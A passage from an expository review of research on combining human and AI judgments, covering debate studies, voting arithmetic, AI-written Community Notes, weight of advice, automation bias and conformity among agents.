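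One condition in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a person joining a discussion between agents. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. They then discussed the question with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each of which was told to defend one of the statements. Each participant in the discussion had three turns of at most 50 words.

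Accuracy rose from 50.5% at the start to 54.3% after reading and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant. The percentages fit 53, 57 and 60 correct answers among 105 people, so the discussion added three. In a separate group that only read the debate, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. On this evidence, reading both sides helps people, but taking part adds little or nothing that an experiment of this size could detect.

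These results carry over only partly to multi-agent debate. In all of these experiments, the debaters had assigned sides and could not concede, so a question could improve only the person's answer. Agents that are free to revise might respond to a question such as "does the second venue include food?" by checking and changing their own answers.

### Choosing between two answers

*Position: Human Don't need to Know the Answer to Help* (2025) proposes giving people an easier task than asking good questions. The method finds a point on which the agents disagree, a language model summarises the dispute, and a person chooses between two options. That choice steers the rest of the debate. The abstract reports that even non-experts can move debates towards more accurate answers this way, but gives no figures for the size of the effect.

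To make the result more accurate, a person only has to do better on the disputed questions than the agents would have done alone. Suppose the agents disagree on 20 questions out of 100 and would settle 10 of them correctly on their own. If one of the two options is always right and the agents always follow the person's choice, a person who picks correctly 12 times adds two correct answers, while one who picks correctly only 8 times loses two.

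Whether intuition is accurate enough will depend on the subject. Before reading anything, people in the five groups studied by Carro and colleagues chose the right statement between 41% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of each began with a false belief about the technology, so the figure is not a fair estimate of intuition in general. But it shows that a gut feeling can come from a misconception. People improved after reading arguments from both sides, and a short summary would leave out much of that material.

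The summary also affects how the person sees the choice. In the party example, the model writing the summary could ask whether food costs extra at the first venue, which the host probably knows, or whether to divide 200 by 25 or by 20. Both questions describe the same dispute, but the second looks like a technicality and hides the one fact that the host could contribute. The model may well choose the second question if it has also missed the importance of the food. The host's "intuition" would then partly reflect the model's opinion, but the agents would receive it as a human's judgment.

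Some indirect evidence suggests that what a person sees before correcting a discussion affects the accuracy of the result. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best when they saw only verified quotations, worse when they saw quotations with arguments, and worst when they saw only arguments, because a debater defending a wrong answer could mislead them more easily without quotations. A summary without evidence is most like showing the judge only arguments. The comparison used only model judges, so people may react differently.

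A good test of the method would show different people several summaries of the same dispute, with the options in both orders, and count how often the wording changes the choice. It would also need a condition in which the choice is made by coin flip. If coin flips helped as much as people did, the benefit would come from breaking the deadlock, not from intuition.

Even a perfectly neutral summary would not help when the agents agree. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) describes this problem in medical question answering, where agents that consult each other agree more, but their agreement becomes a poorer guide to when a person should take over. In the third round of the party example, all three agents answer 8, so the host would never get a question under this method.

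## What does a person's vote add when AI agents vote too?

A person's vote can change a majority decision only when the agents disagree, and it improves the result only if the person is right more often than not in those cases. Suppose two agents and a person vote on a question with two possible answers. Each agent is right 80% of the time, and the person is right 65% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

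Both agents are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the person's vote doesn't change the outcome in either situation. In the remaining 32% the agents disagree, so the person's vote decides, and the person picks the right side 65% of the time. That adds 0.32 × 0.65 = 20.8%, so the majority is right in 84.8% of cases. Adding a person who is less accurate than either agent therefore raises accuracy by 4.8 points compared with trusting one agent or tossing a coin between the two.

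Now suppose the two agents are copies that always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. The person's vote never changes the result, so accuracy stays at 80%.

Suppose the agents are independent again, but the person always sides with whichever agent speaks first. The person still decides 32% of cases, but the first speaker is wrong in half of them. The majority is therefore right in 64% + 16% = 80% of cases, the same as if the first agent had decided alone.

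| | Both agents right | Agents disagree | Person right when they disagree | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 64% | 32% | 65% | 84.8% |
| Agents are copies | 80% | 0% | – | 80% |
| Person follows the first agent | 64% | 32% | 50% | 80% |

In general, the person's vote raises the group's accuracy by the share of disputed cases multiplied by how far the person's accuracy on those cases exceeds 50%. Here that is 32% × 15 points, or 4.8 points. If the agents disagreed on only 10% of questions, the same person would add 1.5 points. Even that may be too high, since questions that divide the agents are probably harder than average for people too.

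A person's vote also adds less when there are more agents. Four independent agents of the same quality split evenly in 15.4% of cases, so a person who breaks their ties adds only 2.3 percentage points to accuracy. In the original example, adding a third independent agent would raise accuracy more than adding the person, to 89.6%, but a third agent that always repeated one of the first two would add nothing. As far as accuracy goes, the case for a human vote therefore depends heavily on whether people make different mistakes from the agents.

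### Voting and talking after an AI debate

Carro and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2026, compared several ways of combining human judgements about AI debates. They report 507 participants, although the groups in their tables add up to 493. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, in which each AI debater had three turns of up to 100 words. One choice was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

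Participants gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each choice. Some went on to discuss the question with other people or with two AI judges, while a comparison group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement. Asterisks mark the gains that were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons:

| What people did | Right before | Right after the debate or adviser | Right after discussion |
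|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6%* | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5%* | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence (the same 72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3%* | – |
| Read a debate, then talked with other people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
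| Read a debate, then talked with two AI judges (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The voting results come from a reanalysis. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted as votes the answers they had given before any discussion. Nobody in the experiment actually voted, and no AI judge's answer was counted.

The gain of 19.4 points also overstates the benefit of voting. Among the individuals in these groups, 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. Majority voting enlarges such a gain because it moves accuracy further from 50%, whether individuals are above or below that level. If three independent people are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 42.5% of the time. If each improves to 58%, the majority reaches 61.9%. So a 13-point improvement in individuals can appear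 as a 19-point improvement in groups, while voting itself adds only about four points to the final accuracy.

Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a plain majority, a difference too small to recommend one method over the other. Confidence did give some indication of who was right, though. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 were right, compared with 61.3% of the whole sample.

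The groups that talked had two to four members and a neutral coordinator, who closed the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. Talking made people more confident but no more accurate. Average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, while the number of right answers went from 80 to 79, as seven people abandoned a right answer and six abandoned a wrong one. Their final accuracy was almost the same as that of the voting groups, so people can reach similar accuracy by voting without a conversation, but these figures don't show that voting is better.

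### What happened to the AI judges

In the mixed rooms, one person discussed the question with two AI judges. The researchers prompted one judge to start with the correct general belief about the technology and the other to start with the false one, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Participants were not told whether they were talking to people or software.

After reading the debate, AI judges with the correct belief improved from 83.7% to 98.8% accuracy, a significant gain, and those with the false belief improved from 22.1% to 32.6%, which was not significant. The discussion then undid most of both gains. Accuracy fell to 88.4% and 24.4% respectively, no longer reliably different from where the judges had started. Their confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, so no one could have used it to tell that their answers were getting worse.

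The two AI judges agreed with each other in 33.7% of rooms both before and after the discussion, which looks as if nothing happened. But the published percentages fit 86 pairs of judges, and from these it is possible to work out what they agreed on:

| | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Both AI judges right | 28 | 20 |
| Both AI judges wrong | 1 | 9 |
| AI judges disagreed | 57 | 57 |

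A person voting with two AI judges can outvote a mistaken judge only if the other judge is right. Suppose each pair of judges had voted with a person who was as accurate on the disputed questions as the human participants were on average. The majority would have been right about 69% of the time before the discussion and about 61% afterwards, even though people were slightly more accurate by then.

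Carro and colleagues did not hold such a vote, and their set-up was unusual. They gave the AI judges opposite beliefs, which kept the judges disagreeing, so a human vote would have decided the result in two-thirds of rooms. Agents that share a model and a prompt would probably disagree much less often. The AI judges were also told to argue for assigned statements, and some of their switches may reflect those instructions more than persuasion.

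### Why discussion can lose what separate votes keep

Suppose the two agents in the opening example talk until they agree, and only then does the person vote. The person's vote never changes the result, so accuracy depends on which agent gives way when they disagree. If the agent with the right answer wins a share *q* of the disputes, accuracy is 64% + 32% × *q*. Discussion is more accurate than having the person break ties only if *q* is above 65%. In the urn model of Choi and colleagues, right and wrong answers have equal influence, which puts *q* at about 50% and accuracy back at 80%.

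In Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges, whether a judge changed its answer often seemed to depend more on whether it was outnumbered than on whether it was wrong. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges prompted with the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those prompted with the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant.

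Final accuracy was 53.8% for the panels that voted separately, 50.0% for those that discussed without having to agree, and 44.0% for those forced to agree. Forced agreement was significantly worse than either alternative. It lowered accuracy mainly in panels where most judges had started with the correct belief, and accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Discussion did help one kind of panel. When Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. In panels of seven copies of Claude, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This fits the idea that discussion helps when members have different things to tell each other. However, the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement. The researchers also didn't test voting in mixed panels, and it might have done just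 as well.

Choi and colleagues found that voting can be much more accurate when agents answer separately. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent solved 81.4% of a set of arithmetic problems, and a vote over five separate answers solved 99%. When all five agents read each other's answers before voting, accuracy was 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

Five independent voters, each with 81.4% accuracy, would reach about 95% by majority vote if there were only one wrong answer to choose. The actual vote did better, presumably because arithmetic mistakes produce many different wrong numbers, so a wrong number rarely gets more votes than the right one. Once the agents read each other's work, several can adopt the same mistake.

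All five agents were the same model, so sharing a model does not mean that agents will always agree. It matters more whether they make the same mistakes. On questions from professional medicine, one agent scored 78.7% and the vote 79.4%, which suggests that the agents mostly lacked the same knowledge. (Debate did slightly better, at 80.5% after two rounds.) A person's vote would seldom change the result on such questions, although this is where an outside opinion could be most valuable.

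Choi and colleagues prove that a vote among enough independent agents almost always gives the right answer if each agent is more likely to choose it than any other answer. But voting makes a group less accurate when its agents are usually wrong. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

People may also lose their independence in discussion, especially under pressure from a group whose members agree. Keeping first votes secret is one safeguard. Losing independence would do the most damage in the opening example, where the person's whole contribution came from judging the disputed cases separately.

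### Pooling doctors' and models' diagnoses

A large test in medicine combined human and AI judgements made without discussion, building on earlier work with doctors alone. In that earlier work, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined separate diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where clinicians solve written cases. Even groups of two doctors significantly outperformed individuals, and accuracy increased with groups of up to nine.

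*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) added language models to the pool. The study used 40,762 responses from doctors to 2,133 cases from the same platform, and gave the same case descriptions to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each doctor or model gave a ranked list of up to five diagnoses, and software matched different names for the same disease.

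A diagnosis earned one point if it was ranked first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the source's past accuracy. They estimated the weights on one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. All doctors shared one weight because many had solved only a few cases.

Suppose two AI models and a doctor have equal weight in a vote, with one point for a first choice and half a point for a second. One model ranks pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, second. The other ranks heart failure first and pulmonary embolism second. The three diagnoses each have one point. If the doctor names only pulmonary embolism, it gets two points and wins. The models' half points could bring pulmonary embolism into a tie because their mistaken first choices were different.

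Four of the five models beat the average doctor, and the five models together outperformed 85% of doctors on the cases each doctor had solved. Adding one doctor still improved every model's results. Adding a good model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

The explanation is that doctors and models missed different diagnoses. Depending on the model, its list omitted the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that in roughly 10% to 21% of all cases the doctor listed the right diagnosis and the model did not. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with doctors, and the difference was especially large when both parties were wrong. This is direct evidence that, as in the opening example, a human vote can be worth more than its accuracy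 suggests because the human makes different mistakes.

It is unclear how far this holds for current agents. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and a doctor added least to the best of them. A stronger model misses less, and doctors may miss the same things it does. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for educational value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound for ordinary practice.

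The doctors gave their diagnoses without seeing any model's answer, so the study measures the value of an independent opinion. It doesn't show how much of that value remains after a doctor has read five confident lists of diagnoses. Zöller and colleagues suggest saving doctors' time by asking for another human opinion only when the first doctor and the models disagree or the doctor is unsure. This concentrates human effort where a vote can change the result, but it misses cases where the doctor and the models confidently agree on the same mistake.

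### When AI writes and only people vote

Another approach lets only people vote. In Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, while only people rate them, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

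The decision rule is not a simple majority. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe a "bridging" algorithm that favours notes rated helpful by people who have usually disagreed in the past. In simplified form, it models each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If only left-leaning raters like a note, the last term accounts for their approval and the helpfulness score stays low. If right-leaning raters like it too, that term can't account for both groups' approval, so the helpfulness score rises. A favourable vote therefore raises the score most when it comes from someone who usually disagrees with the note's other supporters. The rule also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

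Li and Bakker built an AI writer, ran it for three months, and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1% were rated helpful enough for public display, against 18.0% of the human ones. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collected a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18, a significant difference).

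The human raters also marked AI notes as unnecessary more often than human-written ones (36.6% against 25.7% of critical ratings), often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Checking the facts again would not have revealed this mistake, since the facts in the note could be correct.

By June 2026 a single AI system, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed Community Notes and 52% of those shown to the public (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Among posts with a displayed note that month, 42% had only AI-written proposals and 30% had only human-written ones. By 20 September 2026, the average number of notes shown each day was 86% higher than in the four weeks before AI writers arrived.

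Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, take the 42% as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative. It could equally mean that volunteers stop writing once a post has an AI note, or that they never noticed the post. They also measure quality mainly by ratings. The Community Writer includes a model trained on what people previously found helpful, so a high approval rate shows that it has learned what raters like, not necessarily that its notes are accurate.

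People still make the final decision, but software now strongly influences which notes they get to rate. The Community Writer predicts how raters will respond to its drafts and withholds those likely to fail. After posting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it predicts failure with enough confidence. A note normally needs about ten ratings to be shown. Early deletion saves volunteers' time, but it can also mean that a prediction based on three ratings replaces about seven that people would have given.

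Votes are scarce enough to be worth saving. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display one. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. More AI-written notes will not help much if the same volunteers have to rate them all.

X has also tried something closer to a discussion with Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026. A language model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The final versions had significantly higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts, and the improvement was larger when the model adopted a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim. The model adopted 37.7% of suggestions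 that criticised sources, the highest rate for any kind of suggestion, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement.

Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. These rates aren't directly comparable, because 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had attracted no other proposal and may have been harder to annotate or less widely seen. Collaborative notes also had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones.

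Revision makes this shortage worse because each new version needs its own votes. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward, using ratings from people who rated several versions to estimate how everyone else would have responded to the changes.

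## How far does one AI answer pull a person's own?

A person who reads an agent's answer before giving their own no longer judges independently, and independence is much of what makes a human vote worth having. For numerical answers, researchers measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a host expects 20 guests, an AI agent predicts 40, and the host settles on 35. The two estimates were 20 apart and the host moved 15 toward the agent's, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean the host ignored the agent, and a weight of 1 would mean the host adopted its number.

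A weight of 0.75 is high compared with what experiments usually find. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Averaging two independent estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5, usually improves accuracy. So our host seems to give advice too much weight, although people in these experiments mostly gave it too little.

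A plain average is right only when both estimates are equally good. In the model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), people weight each estimate by how precise they believe it to be. The weight of advice is then *r* / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the variance (the average squared error) they expect of their own estimate divided by the variance they expect of the adviser's. If the two variances are equal, *r* is 1 and the weight is 0.5. If the host believes the agent's estimate has a third of the variance of their own, *r* is 3 and the weight is 0.75. Moving three-quarters of the way to the agent's estimate is sensible if that belief is correct, but the formula gives the same weight if it is wrong.

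The measure has smaller flaws too. It is undefined when the agent and the host start at the same number, although the agreement may make the host more confident. It can also be extreme when the two numbers are close. A host who starts at 20, reads 21 and ends at 23 has a weight of 3. Finally, the average weight may not match any individual host's. If three hosts adopt the agent's number and a fourth ignores it, their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 0, but the average is 0.75. People often do choose one of the two numbers instead of blending them.

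When the answers aren't numbers, researchers count how often people change their answer to match the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) records this, as well as how often people end up right after first disagreeing with the AI.

### Separating bias from reasonable trust

Researchers deliberately give people wrong answers to test how advice affects them regardless of its quality. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems. Some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people who could consult the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

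Taken at face value, those figures mean that access to the chatbot raises average accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time, since 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. People would probably trust it less if it were wrong that often. Relying on it could therefore help overall, even though people would get some questions wrong that they would have got right alone.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, made the advice wrong almost every time. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and used a language model that nearly always got them wrong. People could decline to answer. In one experiment with 812 people, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one:

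| | Said "I don't know" | Right answers | Average confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

When no money was at stake, people were right about a third as often with the AI available as without it, and they were more than twice as confident. Putting money at stake reduced the loss of accuracy but barely changed their confidence. In a later experiment, people saw the AI's answer without asking for it, and "I don't know" fell from 35% of answers to 1%.

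These effects are large, but it is reasonable to follow a usually reliable source, even if it sometimes turns out to be wrong. The participants could check the model's answers only against their memory of the films and had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions it would fail. Several newer models often got most of those questions right. A stricter test of automation bias has to give people a way to catch the error.

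### Correcting an AI's figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment with 2,784 people that the International AI Safety Report describes. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was an emissions figure for a particular year and category, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The rules for reading the table were on the same screen.

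The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves. Some gave the figure for the wrong year or category, some contained a misprint, and some broke one of the rules. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Only the remaining seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

Half of the participants only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect. The others also had to enter the correct figure, and the extra work made them accept more suggestions, both right and wrong. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression that adjusted for personal characteristics found no difference. The number of corrections is therefore a poor measure of how well people check.

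A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about sceptical people could explain the difference.

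The experiment also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. A participant who rejected every suggestion would score 57%, and one who accepted every suggestion would score 43%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same suspicion would mostly have led to needless corrections. No group read the tables without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how far the suggestions changed participants' answers.

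### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They had 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation and could change it.

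The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, but decided at random whether its advice was right, so the descriptions were unrelated to the quality of the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
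| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice on easier aircraft (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

(The paper's summary statistics put the overall rates of changing answers about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the cadets still changed much less often.)

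The last row is the best measure of automation bias here, because on the easier aircraft people could see enough to check the advice themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly did.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement. A simpler explanation, that the cadets were better at the task, is hard to rule out. The public scored 52% on the practice aircraft, little better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The difference between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but five aircraft are a crude test of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were mostly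 men and knew considerably more about AI.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. This can do just as much harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The crew might have rejected the same report from a person, though, so this case alone can't show that they did so because it came from a machine.

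In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues counted aversion in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and automation bias in 3.9% and 9.0%, respectively. The higher figures probably don't measure aversion.

Each person saw five easier aircraft, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. The paper's percentages are based on 516 and 1,592 trials, so they seem to include nearly every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the same answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Including these trials also makes automation bias look rarer than it was, so the table above uses only the estimates for wrong advice.

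A better test is to compare how people respond to the same advice when it is labeled as coming from an AI or from a human analyst. If people distrusted advice just because it came from a machine, they should have changed their answers less often under the AI label. Both groups changed them slightly more often under that label, but neither difference was statistically significant.

People who seem averse to a machine's advice may therefore be reluctant to take advice in general. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants adjusted sensibly to how accurate and confident their advisers were, but they still trusted themselves too much, whatever the type of adviser, and missed an average of 13% in accuracy gains. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes this habit to people's confidence in their first answer combined with little trust in the advice.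 *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes another possible reason, which is that people know why they made their own estimate but not why the adviser made theirs.

Some people do seem to be averse to machines in particular. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the original aircraft survey with 9,000 adults. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little relied on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Knowing that a partner is a machine can also change how people behave, even when the machine does its job well. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment with a repeated game in which two players could cooperate or exploit each other. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to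 cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when the partners learned that they were playing a bot. However, the experiment measured cooperation with a machine, not belief in its answers.

Earlier research also found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall. In Beck and colleagues' study, however, participants who began with three wrong suggestions treated the next seven much like everyone else did. Perhaps many of them never noticed the early errors and so had no reason to lose trust.

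### Why people accept wrong advice

Saved effort has some of the most direct support among the causes researchers have proposed. Beck and colleagues assigned the extra work at random, and it made people accept more suggestions. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking less were more likely to defer to the chatbot, although this is only a correlation. Paying for accuracy should help if effort is the problem, but the results conflict. In the film experiment, money at stake reduced requests for AI advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions and improved accuracy. In Beck and colleagues' study, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

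How participants were paid may explain the conflict, since a small gain or loss on every question is harder to ignore than a remote chance of a bonus. But catching some errors took more than effort. Participants in the annotation experiment caught 82% of misprints but only 31% of errors that broke a rule, which someone who doesn't understand the rule can miss even after looking at the table for a long time.

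Trust in the source also matters. In the experiments pooled by Bailey and colleagues, people moved further towards advisers who sounded competent, and the cadets did the same when told that an adviser was well tested. Calling the adviser an AI made little difference in the aircraft experiment. People who trusted AI more also deferred to it more in Shaw and Nave's experiments, as did people with favourable attitudes to AI in the annotation task, but neither study tested the effect of changing people's trust. It would be useful to test whether telling people an AI's actual error rate leads them to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

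People may also look for evidence that a suggestion is right and stop once they find some. The types of error in the annotation task allow a rough check. A figure from the wrong year is somewhere in the table, so a person who searches for it will find it and may feel reassured, while a misprinted figure isn't in the table at all. If people mainly searched for confirmation, they should have caught far more misprints than wrong-year figures, but they caught 82% of misprints and about 77% of wrong-year figures. The types of error also came from different tables, some of which were harder to read, so even this small gap may have another cause. Recording where people look before they accept a suggestion would be a much better test.

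The evidence is thinnest for shared responsibility, the idea that people check less because some of the blame will fall on the machine. Bengio and colleagues note that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and list greater accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed outside AI. The money in the film experiment made people bear the cost of their own errors, but it also gave them a reason to work harder, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) tested whether advice softens the punishment for selfishness. People chose between a selfish and a generous option after receiving advice from GPT-4, from a person or from no one. Blame from others is relevant, but someone who expects less of it can still check carefully.

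### From a single answer to a live discussion

The clearest lesson for live discussions comes from the annotation experiment, which suggests that people will approve more answers when correcting them takes more effort. Approving an agent's answer may take one click, while correcting it means finding the mistake and explaining it, often as new messages keep arriving. Making objections easier wouldn't necessarily improve the result, because people may then also object to more answers that are right.

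The size of the pull is harder to generalize to discussions between agents. In the aircraft task and in experiments on the weight of advice, people commit to a first answer before they see the advice. A person who joins a discussion between agents often reads it first and may never have had a separate answer. Without that answer, researchers can't calculate the weight of advice, and the person may be easier to sway.

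Agents in a discussion also give reasons and respond to objections, whereas the advice in most of these experiments was a bare answer. If people discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons for it, an agent that explains itself could influence them more. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study with 572 participants, people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity, some after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed what people did with the money. People know their own priorities when they decide about a donation, so the result may be weak evidence about factual questions on which the agents seem better informed.

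The film experiments come closer to that situation, because participants were asked factual questions and did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Most of those who would have said "I don't know" gave an answer instead. In a vote among agents, such a person would vote instead of abstaining and might well repeat an agent's answer, which would add a human vote but no new knowledge.

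## Is the pull stronger when several agents agree?

A host who gets 10 and then reads three answers of 8 might switch because three agents seem less likely to be wrong than one. Or the host might still believe in 10 but switch because holding out alone is uncomfortable. Psychologists call the first informational influence and the second normative influence. Both produce conformity, but a secret ballot would separate them, because a host who had only given way to pressure could still vote for 10.

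### How much evidence agreement provides

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the host has no idea which is right, and each agent is right 80% of the time. The odds that one agent's answer is right are then 4 to 1. If three agents agree and their errors are independent, the odds multiply to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which makes the answer about 98% likely to be right. If the agents are copies that always answer alike, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

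Real agents are probably somewhere between copies and fully independent. If three agents answer as copies half of the time and independently the other half, all three are right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 51.2% = 65.6% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%. When they agree, the odds that they are right are about 6 to 1, or 86%. This is much closer to the figure for one agent than to the figure for three independent agents.

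Agents built on the same model share its training and many of its blind spots. In a debate they also conform to each other, which makes their answers even less independent. Batra and colleagues estimated from debates of this kind that three agreeing agents were worth about one independent voter, although the host sees three names and three sets of reasons.

### One, three or five agents

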